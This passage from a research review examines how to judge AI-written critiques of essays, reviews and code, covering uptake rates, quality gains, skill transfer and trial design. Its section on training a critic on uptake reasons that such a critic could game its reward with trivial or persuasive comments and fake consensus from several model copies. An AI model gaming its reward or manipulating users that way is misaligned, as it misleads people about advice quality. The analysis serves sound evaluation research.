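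The effect of highlights on speed also depended on the type of text. The researchers compared each translator's speed in the main task with their speed in a later task without highlights. About two thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long. About the same proportion were faster with them on social media posts, by up to three times. The later task used different documents, so differences between the texts may explain some of this.

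Pointing out likely errors may have added so little because professional translators read every sentence anyway. However, each condition had only three translators per language, so one unusually fast person could change an average, and the study could detect only large differences. The translation system, NLLB, was also much smaller than today's largest language models.

### Writing help for job seekers

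The study with the most convincing outcome is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), which tested a writing checker rather than a chatbot. The experiment ran on a large online marketplace where employers hire people for design, writing, administrative and software jobs. Between 8 June and 14 July 2021, 480,948 people signed up and wrote a profile that would serve as their résumé. A random half of them had a writing checker that underlined possible problems and suggested alternatives, such as "Tiny rooms" for "Rooms that are tiny". The other half wrote without help.

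People who had the checker made fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, with most of the improvement among the weakest writers. Those with the checker were also 8% more likely to be hired (95% interval 3% to 13%). This is a relative increase, so if, hypothetically, 30 in every 1,000 people would have found work without the checker, about 32 would have with it. They sent no more applications than the others and didn't ask for higher pay, so they probably did better because of how employers read their profiles.

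Employers' private ratings at the end of the job averaged 8.84 out of 10 for people who had used the checker and 8.835 for the others. The checker group's ratings should have been lower if polished writing had misled employers into hires they regretted. The researchers conclude that clear writing helps employers see what a candidate can do, rather than acting as a sign of ability. The ratings aren't a very sensitive test, because the extra hires made up only about 7% of hires in the checker group, and even quite poor work by them would barely change the average. The researchers calculate that they would still have had an 80% chance of noticing if the extra hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse.

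This experiment avoids most of the problems in the others. The comparison group had the same task, and the judges were employers with money at stake and no connection with the tool. They read the text during normal hiring and were not asked to grade it. The study also measures the effect of *offering* the checker, including to people who ignored every suggestion, which is what a platform needs to know when deciding whether to install one.

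But job applicants compete with each other, so some of the extra jobs may have gone to people with the checker at the expense of people without it. The researchers say they can't measure this. If everyone had the checker, the advantage might shrink. The edits were also mostly surface revisions to short texts, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model's comments can improve the argument of a paper.

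### Compared with students

About half of the German pupils on FelloFish changed nothing after feedback, compared with nearly three quarters of ICLR reviewers. This difference doesn't show that professionals are more stubborn, because the pupils were doing schoolwork set partly as practice, whereas the reviewers had already submitted their reviews and had other things to do. The authors who used Google's tool came from much the same community as the reviewers, and many said they had spent hours repairing proofs or running experiments. Having something to gain from the revision may matter more than being a professional, though a log of edits and a voluntary survey are hardly comparable measures.

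The weakest writers gained most from the résumé checker. The same may be true of weaker pupils, although regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern among them. The ICLR system gave no comments on 12% of the reviews it was meant to help because it rated them good enough already. A professional with a good draft may well be right not to revise it.

Almost nothing in these studies measures whether professionals trust AI feedback too much. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors to test translators' thoroughness, but they put the errors in the translations, not in the feedback. Tao and colleagues gave students deliberately wrong advice on their own work, but none of these studies did so with professionals. Complaints about inaccurate comments come only from authors who noticed the inaccuracies. An author who believed a false alarm about a correct proof and spent two hours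 rewriting it could have reported in the survey that the tool had found a gap that took more than an hour to fix.

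## Why a high uptake rate need not mean a better text

Thakkar and colleagues counted the comments that reviewers followed across nearly 19,000 reviews, but they had people judge the quality of only 100. Most of that difference is explained by how much more work it takes to judge quality. A program can compare two versions of a text in seconds, whereas a judge has to read both, and a fair test also needs revisions by people who got no critique. Developers of feedback tools therefore tend to publish uptake rates, and readers can easily take a high rate as evidence that the texts got better.

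### What uptake has going for it

Uptake is easy to count and available as soon as somebody saves a new version. Unlike ratings of feedback, it also records what people did. In several of the trials above, including Farrokhnia and colleagues', the highest-rated feedback did not lead to significantly better revisions.

Uptake is also measured separately for each comment. If an essay receives ten comments and its mark goes up by five points, nobody can tell from the mark which comments helped.

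There is also a theoretical reason to care about uptake. In their work on peer feedback among students, Nelson and Schunn (2009) treat acting on a comment as a step between receiving it and writing a better text. A comment that nobody acts on can hardly improve anything. Wu and Schunn (2021), in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance*, found that secondary students who revised more also improved more in their writing. But they counted all revisions, and keen students may both revise more and improve more.

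So a very low uptake rate is reasonable evidence against a critic, but a high rate is much weaker evidence in its favour, as the proposal experiment shows.

### Lower uptake, better changes

Tao and colleagues gave each student four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, and required some students to justify each decision. The acceptance rates let us calculate how many sound and flawed suggestions the average student in each group accepted.

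Suppose every sound change improves the proposal by an amount *g* and every flawed change damages it by an amount *h*. The proposal of a student in the selection-only group then gains 3.24*g* and loses 2.60*h*. The changes do net harm if *h* is more than about 1.25 times *g* (3.24/2.60).

| | Selection only | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted, out of 4 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, out of 4 | 2.60 | 1.64 |
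| Uptake rate, all suggestions | 73% | 64% |
| Sound share of the accepted changes | 55% | 68% |
| Net harm if *h* is more than | 1.25*g* | 2.1*g* |

The justification group had a lower uptake rate but a larger net gain, whatever the values of *g* and *h*, because it accepted slightly more sound changes and far fewer flawed ones. If a flawed change does as much damage as a sound one does good, the net gain is 0.64*g* without reasons and 1.80*g* with them.

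This is only an illustration, because nobody graded the revised proposals and the real values of *g* and *h* are unknown. Using a single value for each is also crude, because an invented theory with fictitious references probably does more damage than a hypothesis that comes too late in the text.

The result also depends heavily on how often the critic is wrong, and half of these suggestions were flawed by design. If only one in twenty were flawed and the selection-only students still accepted suggestions at the same rates, the accepted changes would be harmful overall only if a flawed change did more than about 24 times as much damage as a sound one did good. That seems unlikely for most class essays, but it's quite possible when the flawed change is a fabricated citation in a published paper or a security hole in a payment system.

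The same rates show that uptake is a poor way to tell good critics from bad ones. Among selection-only students, a critic that was always right would get 81% uptake, one that was right half the time 73%, and one that was always wrong 65%. Each extra percentage point of soundness would raise uptake by only 0.16 points, because these students accepted sound advice only 16 points more often than unsound advice. In the justification group, it would raise uptake by 0.45 points. Comparing two tools by uptake therefore works only as well as their users can tell good advice from bad, and it can mislead when the users differ. A critic that was right 70% of the time would get about 73% uptake from the justification group, the same as a critic that was right half the time would get from the selection-only group.

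### What happened to the code

Zhong and colleagues measured how adopted suggestions changed the code, which most studies of code review do not do. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each about particular lines of code in one of 300 open-source projects on GitHub. AI agents started 56% of the conversations, and people started the rest.

In their comments, agents suggested 88,011 code replacements and people suggested 25,673. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the pull request was merged. By this definition, the adoption rates were 16.6% for agents and 56.5% for people, as quoted earlier.

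Developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. But the agents made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, and developers left some 73,000 of the agents' suggestions unused. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad suggestion, and neither the adoption rate nor the number adopted includes that time.

Developers were no more likely to adopt suggestions on apparently more important subjects, such as defects. They adopted 16.7% of AI agents' suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about clarity, style and structure. For human reviewers, the figures were 53.7% and 59.2%. Developers most often adopted human suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class (75.8%). Suggestions about defects may do no better because they are more often wrong, or because a developer has to think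 harder before accepting one.

The researchers took 8,985 adopted suggestions that changed source code, applied each one separately to the file it was made for, and calculated 111 measurements of the code before and after. Nine of these differed significantly between suggestions from people and from agents. Six concern cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes a program can take through a piece of code and goes up by one with each `if` statement.

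| Average change per adopted suggestion | From people | From AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Functions | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |

The paper's abstract says complexity increased more after agents' suggestions than after people's, but people's suggestions reduced it slightly. Both changes are small. A hundred adopted suggestions from agents would add about 24 lines and four routes through the code, while a hundred from people would add about nine lines and remove six routes.

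Zhong and colleagues warn that adopting agents' suggestions without careful review could make code harder to maintain. That is a fair concern, since each extra path through the code is one more thing to test and for the next developer to understand. But added complexity doesn't necessarily make code worse. In one of their own examples, a reviewer asks for a null check, which makes sure that a variable holds a value before the program uses it. The check adds a line and a path, but it can prevent a crash. Likewise, the function parse_quantity gets more complex when a developer adds the missing test that rejects zero and negative numbers, but it needs that test to work correctly.

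The agents may also have been fixing different problems from people. Defects accounted for 38% of the agents' suggestions but only 2% of people's, and fixing a defect often means adding a check. The published comparison pools all types of suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from this mix. Some of the agents' extra checks may also have been pointless, testing for a missing value where the value is always present. The measurements don't distinguish useful checks from pointless ones and, as the researchers acknowledge, don't capture security weaknesses or how prone the code is to faults.

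Agents also differed. Adopted suggestions from one tool, Greptile, lowered complexity by 0.979 on average, but this doesn't prove the code improved, because nobody checked whether the simpler versions still did everything they should.

### Advice from classmates, followed and rated

Some studies of peer feedback have recorded both whether students followed each comment and whether they should have. Wu and Schunn, in *When peers agree, do students listen?*, studied 107 students taking an advanced English course at six American secondary schools. Each student wrote an essay on how a passage's author persuades readers, received anonymous comments from four classmates, and revised.

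Two writing experts compared the drafts and coded a comment as implemented if a change looked like an attempt to respond to it. Expert raters also judged how following each comment would affect the essay. The best comments would raise its score on the marking rubric, and the next group would improve it too little to change the score. The rest would have no effect, do some good and some harm, or make the essay worse. The main analysis covers 1,582 comments on matters such as the thesis, evidence and organisation.

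Students acted on 61% of these comments and favoured the better ones. With other features of the comments and students held constant, the odds of acting on a comment in the top two groups were 1.68 times the odds for the rest. The published correlation between quality and implementation implies that students acted on roughly 65% of the good comments and 51% of the poor ones. That 14-point gap is close to the 16-point gap among Tao and colleagues' selection-only students, though the tasks and the definitions of a bad comment were quite different.

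Repetition affected uptake more than quality did. Each step from one comment on a topic to two, and from two to three or more, multiplied the odds that a student acted on a comment by 2.14, for poor and good comments alike. Students acted on 143 poor comments whose topic had come up more than once. In 104 of those cases, a good comment covered the same problem, so the student may have followed that one even though the poor comment was also counted as acted on. In the other 39, only poor comments called for the change. For example, two classmates wrongly told one student that the essay had no thesis, and the student revised accordingly.

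How a comment was written also affected its odds of implementation when its quality was the same. An explanation raised the odds by about half, and each spelling mistake lowered them by about 14%, though a misspelt comment can still be good advice.

Wu and Schunn left out the 346 comments on language because there were too few to analyse properly. The raters thought that only 10% of those comments would raise the essay's score, compared with 35% of the comments on content and organisation.

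Even this study did not measure how much the texts improved. The raters predicted the effect each comment would have if the student followed it as written, and a clumsy attempt still counted as implementation.

### Hard cases

A critique is useful here if it improves the quality of the text. Judging it by its uptake can give a different answer.

Suppose the economics student gets an AI-written comment that she never explains who gains from the price floor on almond milk. She does explain it, in her third paragraph. But when she rereads that paragraph, she notices she wrote that demand for oat milk falls, when it should rise. She corrects this and dismisses the comment. The uptake is zero, but the comment still led her to improve the essay.

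This wrong comment was useful by the definition. But it's odd to give the critic much credit, because any remark that sent her back to the third paragraph would have worked as well. A more trusting student might also have added a redundant sentence and missed the real mistake. It makes more sense to judge a critic by its average effect on many people than by what one of them happened to find.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 code suggestions from AI agents that developers had answered but not adopted. The most common reason, at 28.7%, was that the suggestion was incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently. Those suggestions apparently identified something worth changing, but the study counts them as not adopted. The 24% can't be applied to suggestions that developers ignored, because the sample includes only those that got a reply, and most conversations that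 agents opened got none.

A critique can also be right but make no difference. Suppose the student realises on the way home that she has left out the almond milk market. That evening she finds the same point in the model's comments and writes the paragraph she was going to write anyway. The comment counts as taken up, but the quality gain is zero. It may have saved her some time or stopped her from forgetting, but comparing the drafts wouldn't show either. This problem probably inflates uptake most for critics that raise obvious points, since writers are most likely to notice those themselves.

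A trivial correction can improve a text, but only slightly. Suppose a model changes "prices rises" to "prices rise", and the student, who hadn't noticed the mistake, accepts. The comment was right, and accepting it raises both uptake and quality, but the gain in quality is too small to change the score on most rubrics. Thirty such corrections might greatly improve an essay that is hard to read, but they would barely matter in a fluent one.

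### Training a critic on uptake

The size of the gain matters a great deal if developers train the critic by reinforcement learning with uptake as the reward. The critic will then probably learn to make the comments that people accept most readily, and those are often trivial.

Yu and Xie's students acted on 86% of ChatGPT's comments about surface errors and 32% of its comments about meaning. These rates are uncertain, but they can serve as an example. Suppose a critic makes ten comments on an essay. Acting on a surface comment is worth 1 point, and acting on a comment about meaning is worth 5.

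| Comments about meaning, out of ten | Uptake rate | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 16.0 |
| 6 | 54% | 13.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 10.8 |
| 0 | 86% | 8.6 |

Training on uptake would push the critic down this table, because every step increases its reward, even though it makes the essay worse than it could have been. The same would happen if a comment on meaning were worth anything more than about 2.7 points (86 divided by 32). A critic that ran out of errors to point out could also suggest harmless rewording, such as "is more expensive" for "costs more".

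Rewarding the number of accepted comments instead of the rate would encourage the critic to post as many comments as people would tolerate. The agents that matched human reviewers in adopted suggestions, but made over three times as many suggestions in total, would score as well as the humans.

ByteDance applied a mild version of this selection, without reinforcement learning, when it pruned its review rules. Removing the incorrect rules was surely an improvement. Removing rules because developers ignored them is riskier, since people also ignore comments that are important but hard to act on.

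Training a critic on uptake would also give it little incentive to be right. With the selection-only students, a flawed suggestion would earn 0.65 of a point on average and a sound one 0.81. The critic might make up that difference more easily by writing persuasively than by giving better advice. Wu and Schunn's results suggest it could do so by explaining every comment, sound or not, or by making the same point several times. Repetition from a single copy of a model might only annoy people, but a tool could post comments from several copies, which would look like agreement among independent reviewers even though the copies share the same mistakes.

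These are calculations from other people's data, not results from a training run, so it is uncertain how far a real critic would go in this direction. Classmates also have social reasons to listen to one another, which may not apply when the feedback comes from a machine.

### Weighting uptake by importance

Much of the trouble comes from treating every comment as equal, and the best defence of uptake is that it doesn't have to. Researchers could give each comment a weight for how much the text would improve if the reviser followed it, and then calculate the share of the total weight that the reviser acted on:

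weighted uptake = total weight of the comments acted on / total weight of all comments

Suppose the economics student gets nine comments about commas, each with a weight of 1, and one about her failure to discuss the almond milk market, with a weight of 10. If she fixes only the commas, her uptake rate is 90% and her weighted uptake is 9/19, or 47%. If she adds only the paragraph on almond milk, her uptake rate falls to 10% and her weighted uptake rises to 53%.

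Flawed comments should have negative weights, which makes it simpler to add up the weights of the comments the reviser followed than to calculate a share. The calculation with *g* and *h* produced this sum for the proposal experiment. If the weights are accurate, the sum estimates the quality gain itself, provided that the reviser makes the changes properly, that they don't interfere with each other, and that she wouldn't have made them anyway.

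Weighted uptake has an advantage over grading the final text because it gives a result for every comment and shows which ones improved the text. In the economics course, the grading error on a single essay was larger than the gain from the feedback, so the effect was visible only across hundreds of essays. Wu and Schunn's quality ratings are a rough version of such weights, and their two raters agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.69) when they had a rubric.

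Raters may not agree on how to weight comments by importance. Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed only weakly about the biggest problem in a very short story, and the largest weight depends on that judgement. The critic must not set the weights either, because a critic trained on its own estimates could earn a higher reward by rating trivial problems as critical.

Another problem is that the formula covers only the comments the critic makes. A critic that mentions the nine commas and overlooks the almond milk would get 100% weighted uptake from a diligent student. Wu and Schunn similarly note that, in error detection, a reviewer who finds 80% of the problems may miss the 20% that matter most. This can be fixed by having an expert first list all the problems in the draft, then dividing by their total weight. The same critic then gets 47%, and it can't raise its score by leaving out the hard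 problems.

Even so, the result would not show whether the student was already planning to write the paragraph, and someone would have to read it to check the economics. An expert also has to study every draft before the critic sees it, so this version of uptake loses most of the convenience that made the simple one attractive.

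## Better texts and better writers

Weighted uptake, like a mark on the final draft, measures what happened to one text. A teacher can't tell from either whether the student could write the next essay better without help. Suppose the economics student reads the comment about almond milk, looks up substitutes and adds a good paragraph. If next month's essay is about a tax on coffee, she may think of tea as a substitute by herself, or she may wait for a comment to remind her.

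Quality gain, then, is a gain in the text. A gain in skill needs its own definition:

skill gain = quality of later unaided work by people who had critiques − quality of later unaided work by similar people who did not

"Unaided" means nobody gets a critique on the later task. Researchers call that task a transfer test if it is new and a delayed test if it comes after a gap.

Teachers care mostly about whether students become better writers, since the essays themselves are rarely needed. A developer fixing a security hole before a release may need only the better text. But she also benefits from improving her own skill if she needs it to tell good comments from bad ones.

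### Better essays, the same quiz scores

Lu and colleagues measured both gains in the economics course, where AI-mediated feedback led to better revisions. The day after each final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economics in the assignment. Graders marked the answers without knowing which kind of feedback each student had received.

Scores averaged 59% with AI-mediated feedback and 56% without it, but the comparison group had a larger share of its results from the harder of two quizzes, which is enough to produce the gap. Scores on that quiz, the second, were about 35 points lower, and it supplied 59% of the comparison group's results against 49% of the AI-mediated group's. In the statistical model, which accounts for the assignment, the student and the assistant, the AI-mediated group scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (b = −0.007,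 p = 0.31).

Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice with each idea, and they recommend several varied exercises for each one. For example, an essay gives a student roughly one chance to propose a policy that would correct a market failure.

The small improvement in drafts may also explain the result. Ten extra points on the final draft went with only about 0.9 extra points on the quiz. AI-mediated feedback raised draft scores by about five points, so we would expect less than half a point more on the quiz, even if better drafts caused higher quiz scores. The statistical model also controls for the quality of the final draft, which excludes any learning that came from writing a better one, but including that learning would hardly change the result because it would add so little.

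The quiz was voluntary, and fewer students took it in the AI-mediated group both times (71% against 78%, then 84% against 91%), though neither gap is statistically significant on its own. If weaker students were more likely to skip the quiz, the AI-mediated group's scores are slightly inflated. The comparison group also had comments from trained assistants, so the result is compatible with both groups having learnt a lot from feedback.

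### Other tests without the critic

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises four randomised trials in which people did further work after the feedback had stopped. Two of them, by Meyer and colleagues and by Kinder and colleagues, are the source of the earlier results on revision and on justifying decisions. In the other two, programming students got a model's explanations of compiler errors, the messages that appear when a program won't build.

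| Trial | Who took part | Later work without the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 459 German upper secondary students | An essay on a new topic | d = 0.13, not significant |
| Kinder and colleagues | 269 trainee teachers | A new case to judge | Better justifications, decisions no more accurate |
| Pankiewicz and Baker | 248 university students | A test two months after the first one | Similar scores, but finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
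| Zhou and colleagues | 257 beginners | The second half of each course module | Almost all earlier benefits gone |

Meyer and colleagues' trial leaves open whether students kept most of the benefit of feedback when they wrote a new essay, or none of it. Feedback had a significant effect on the revised essay (d = 0.19), but its effect on the new essay was not significant (d = 0.13, p = 0.259). Judging by the p-value, the 95% interval for the second effect runs from about −0.1 to 0.36, which includes both zero and the revision effect. Detecting a true d of 0.13 with 80% probability would take over 900 students in each group.

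The trainees in Kinder and colleagues' study justified their decisions better than the comparison group on a new case, so they had apparently learned something about how to argue. This was a fairly hard test, because the comparison group's expert text included the correct decision on the first case.

Pankiewicz and Baker's students also seem to have benefited, since they worked about 18% faster without the feedback and scored about as well as the others. Zhou and colleagues switched the feedback on for 72 tasks and off for 69. While it was on, students' final submissions scored slightly higher and fewer students ran over the time limits. Once it was off, they did about as well as students who had never had it.

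The feedback seems to have helped the students with the tasks at hand but taught them little that lasted. They did worse when they lost it, but this isn't evidence that they had become dependent on it, because they did no worse than the students who never had it.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom experiment that comes closer to showing dependence. Students who got a model's hints did better on the tasks with hints. On eight tasks without hints, their early submissions were less successful than the other group's, but the gap shrank as they resubmitted. They also solved those tasks faster. Perhaps they were used to submitting early and waiting for a hint. Mihaylova and colleagues conclude that these mixed results don't establish a general loss of independent performance.

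### Feedback goes to people who are struggling

Mihaylova and colleagues' data show how easily course records can suggest that feedback harms students. They studied an online web development course from September 2025 to June 2026, in which a model commented on incorrect submissions to ordinary exercises. Students also built a final project in steps spread across the course, and the researchers analyzed steps without these comments.

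Students who had received the model's feedback earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve the project steps. The feedback may not have caused this, because these students also differed from the others on project steps they had begun before they first received it. When the researchers compared the same students before and after their first feedback, the change was uncertain.

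The system's design makes such a difference likely. The model commented only on wrong submissions, so students who rarely made mistakes rarely got feedback. For most of the period, students also had to opt in. Weaker students probably got more feedback, much as people who see a lot of doctors tend to be less healthy.

Students also may not have read every hint attached to their submissions, and the researchers didn't measure other help, including a separate AI chat assistant in the course. The system used o3-mini, then GPT-5-mini, then GPT-5.5, but only five of the 262 students eligible for the project analysis came from the GPT-5.5 period, so the study provides almost no evidence about the newest model's effect on later work.

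### One critic, three arrangements

*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) reports the largest experiment with a delayed test. It covered 1,176 first-year students in compulsory biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities. Ates randomly assigned 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback. Over six weeks, students wrote three scientific arguments of 350 to 500 words and revised each one.

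Three of the groups got comments from GPT-5, with the same prompts and settings. The model could point out missing evidence or unsupported claims but could not rewrite the text. Two weeks after the last writing cycle, students wrote an argument on a new topic, under supervision and without the model or the internet. Raters scored all the texts from 4 to 16 on the claim, evidence, reasoning and treatment of limitations.

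| Feedback design | What happened before revision | Gain from draft to revision | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| Direct | Comments from GPT-5 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Reflective | Self-evaluation, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Hybrid | Self-evaluation, two classmates, then GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Direct AI feedback improved the texts more than classmates' comments did (d = 0.25), but students who had received it scored slightly lower on the unaided test (d = −0.12). The second difference isn't significant (p = 0.149), so it doesn't establish that direct AI feedback harmed the students, but they seem to have lost the advantage they had while revising. Students who had judged their own drafts first did better on the test than those with direct feedback, by 0.39 standard deviations in the reflective group and 0.48 in the hybrid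 group.

On a separate test of scientific concepts, the direct group scored about the same as the peer group. The hybrid group scored higher than the direct group (d = 0.23). The reflective group also scored higher than the direct group, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance.

In the second-to-last column, having students evaluate their own draft before seeing GPT-5's comments was associated with an extra 0.66 points, more than the 0.57-point difference between GPT-5 and classmates. A critic judged by its users' revisions could therefore look much better or worse depending on what those users did just before reading its comments.

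The experiment can't show that the order of the steps caused the improvement. Reflective and hybrid students spent more time on guided evaluation of their work, and hybrid students wrote a memo explaining which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected. No group evaluated its own drafts without the model, so the experiment can't rule out that self-evaluation alone would have helped as much. Comparisons with the peer group are also hard to interpret, because its students both received comments and reviewed classmates' essays, and finding faults in other people's arguments may be good practice for writing one's own.

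Ates found that uptake and students' planning and monitoring of their revision accounted for a bit over 40% of the reflective and hybrid groups' advantage on the unaided test. The measure of uptake may favour those groups, because coders counted a revision as aligned with feedback if it addressed a point from any source the student had, including her self-evaluation. Students with more sources therefore had more ways to make a revision that counted.

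Ates registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that he picked the outcomes to suit the results. But he ran and analysed the study alone, other researchers can get the data only on request, and two weeks is a short delay for a claim about lasting skill. The study is worth repeating with equal time for every group.

Work on programming hints from before language models is compatible with his explanation. Mihaylova and colleagues describe a study by Marwan and colleagues in which hints with explanations improved people's performance on the tasks they came with. Later benefits appeared only for skills that people had already practised, and only in a follow-up analysis of people who had also explained the hints to themselves.

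### Would losing skill make people worse judges?

Even people who use a critic only to get correct work may have reason to worry about losing skill. Someone who relies on critiques gets less practice at finding faults, so she may become worse at it and accept more bad comments. The critic would then help her less each year, even if it hadn't changed.

The first step of this argument, that critiques reduce skill, has not been shown. None of the trials above found that people who had acted on a model's feedback ended up clearly less able than a comparison group. However, Ates cites work by Darvishi and colleagues suggesting that AI help with peer feedback may make students more dependent on the tool. The trials also lasted only between a single lesson and a semester, so they would not detect slow losses over several years of professional work.

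The second step, that less skilled people use critiques less well, has better support. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than experienced ones did. Ates found that, on the unaided test, direct AI feedback did worst relative to the reflective and hybrid designs among students who started with weaker skills in using feedback. He hadn't planned that analysis, and it was the only one of several similar analyses to give a significant result.

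Skill may matter even when the feedback is correct. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) covered 6,693 submissions by 215 students. Plain-language hints were associated with more completed exercises. Some students instead got test cases, inputs meant to make the program fail, but even valid ones didn't reduce the number of further submissions. The researchers suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use them. A student who learns that her function wrongly accepts −3 still has to work out which line is at fault. However, in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who spotted the wrong assertions.

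Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument by measuring how well the same people tell sound comments from flawed ones before and after long use of a critic, so it remains a conjecture. To illustrate the possible harm, suppose that a reviser's acceptance rates slipped from those of Tao and colleagues' students who gave reasons to those of the students who only chose, and that each change she accepted added a point if sound and subtracted one if flawed. With ten comments, two of them flawed, her expected gain would fall from about 6.1 points to 5.2. With five flawed, it would fall from about 2.3 to 0.8. The loss of judgement would matter least while the critic was good, so she might not notice it until she had to rely on a worse one.

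## Designing a test of critiques with human revisers

Judging a critique by how much a text improves depends on five premises. Researchers can check all five, but the trial needs a separate feature for each.

| Premise | Design choice |
|---|---|
| The reviser engages with the critique | Count everyone assigned to get it, and log who opened it |
| Acceptance tracks correctness | Include some comments that are known to be wrong |
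| The changes reach what matters | Label comments and changes as surface or substantive |
| The gain exceeds what the person would have achieved alone | Randomly assign some people to revise without a critique |
| The judge is independent of the critic | Use raters who don't know which texts had a critique, and outcomes outside the critic's rubric |

### What to compare the critique with

A control group that revises without feedback shows how much people improve a draft just by revising it. In the Hong Kong trial, students without GPT-3.5's feedback improved more than half as much as students with it, so without a control group the researchers would have credited the feedback with more than twice its real effect.

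People who revise alone are getting harder to find. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 129 students (46%) said they had used AI on their first drafts, mostly to improve the writing, even though they had only 20 minutes in class. A student in the unaided group can just as easily paste her essay into a chatbot. If 40% of that group got equally good feedback that way, a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be measured as 0.12. Supervising the revision prevents this, and where that isn't possible, researchers can at least ask both groups what help they used.

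People who get nothing to read may also see no reason to try, as the Hong Kong students' low motivation suggests. A further group could therefore get general advice about the assignment. A stricter option is to give each student the comments a model wrote about a classmate's essay, which look just as specific but mostly don't apply to the student's own. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) made a similar comparison in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, with models playing students. The models got feedback on the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, feedback on a different misunderstanding, or only a statement that the answer was wrong. If real students improved as much with comments on a classmate's essay as with comments on their own, the content of the critique would hardly matter. Teachers may refuse to hand out irrelevant comments on work that counts towards a grade, in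 which case general advice is the better choice.

A trial that tests whether a model could take over a teacher's job of giving feedback needs a group that revises with human feedback. The result will depend on who writes that feedback and how long they spend on each essay, so researchers should report both. They should also decide in advance how much worse than the teachers the model could be and still be acceptable. Otherwise, it's easy to mistake the lack of a significant difference in a small trial for proof that the two are equally good.

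A developer choosing between two versions of a critic can compare them directly. Revisers in both groups get comments on their own drafts, so their motivation should be about the same. The better version could still be worse than no critic, so a third group that revises alone is worth including.

### Counting everyone

Researchers should compare everyone assigned to get a critique with everyone assigned to the other group, including people who never opened the critique. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Thakkar and colleagues did this when they compared changes in the length of ICLR reviews, and their feedback group included 3,521 reviews that never got a comment.

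The drawback is that people who change nothing dilute the measured effect. Suppose a critique improves essays by 0.4 standard deviations among students who revise with it, but only half of the students revise. If the others gain nothing, the average effect is 0.2. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each arm (each group being compared):

n = 16 / d²

With this many people, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed is proportional to 1/d², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

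| Share who revise | Average effect if revisers gain 0.4 | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 178 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 400 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 1,600 |

The third row is close to what Jansen and colleagues found in German schools, where about half of the students changed nothing. The last row resembles the ICLR trial, where about a quarter of the reviewers who got comments updated their reviews. Comparing two similar critics can take just as many people. If one improves essays by 0.3 and the other by 0.2, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.1, which again requires about 1,600 people per arm.

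Lu and colleagues calculated that their economics trial needed 350 students in total to detect a d of 0.30, close to the 356 that the rule gives. But the rule is for trials that assign people one at a time, and they assigned whole sections with their teaching assistants. Students in the same section resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per section and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between sections. With 32 students per section and a ρ of 0.05, the trial would need about two and a half times as many students. Lu and colleagues avoided much of this problem because each assistant worked under both conditions.

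Researchers can also reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for first-draft scores. If the correlation between first and final scores is r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 would cut 400 people per arm to about 200.

A trial large enough to detect a difference in how students rate feedback can be far too small to detect a difference in the quality of their revisions. In Meyer and colleagues' German trial, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, students rated the model's feedback as much more useful than a general instruction to revise (d = 1.19), but the effect on their revisions was only d = 0.19. About a dozen students per arm would be enough to detect the first effect, but the second would require more than 400.

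Surveys have a similar problem with missing people. Zafar and Yousaf report that 86% of their students found a model's feedback useful, but this is 37 of the 43 who answered the survey. Another nine got feedback on an essay but didn't answer. The share for all 52 students could be from 71% to 88%, depending on what those nine thought.

### Why the people who used the feedback are a misleading group

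Leaving out students who ignored the critique could bias the comparison, because students choose whether to use the critique even when researchers assign it. Including them dilutes the measured effect but avoids this bias.

Suppose a critique has no effect. In each arm, half of the students are keen and improve by 8 marks when they revise, and the other half improve by 2. Only the keen students follow the critique. Comparing the full arms correctly shows no effect, since both gain 5 marks on average. Comparing students who followed the critique with the whole unaided arm makes it appear to add 3 marks, and comparing them with the students who ignored it makes it appear to add 6. Adjusting for first-draft scores wouldn't remove this bias if keen and less keen students wrote equally good first drafts. The bias can also go the other way, as in Mihaylova and colleagues' programming course, where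 students got feedback only when they had made a mistake.

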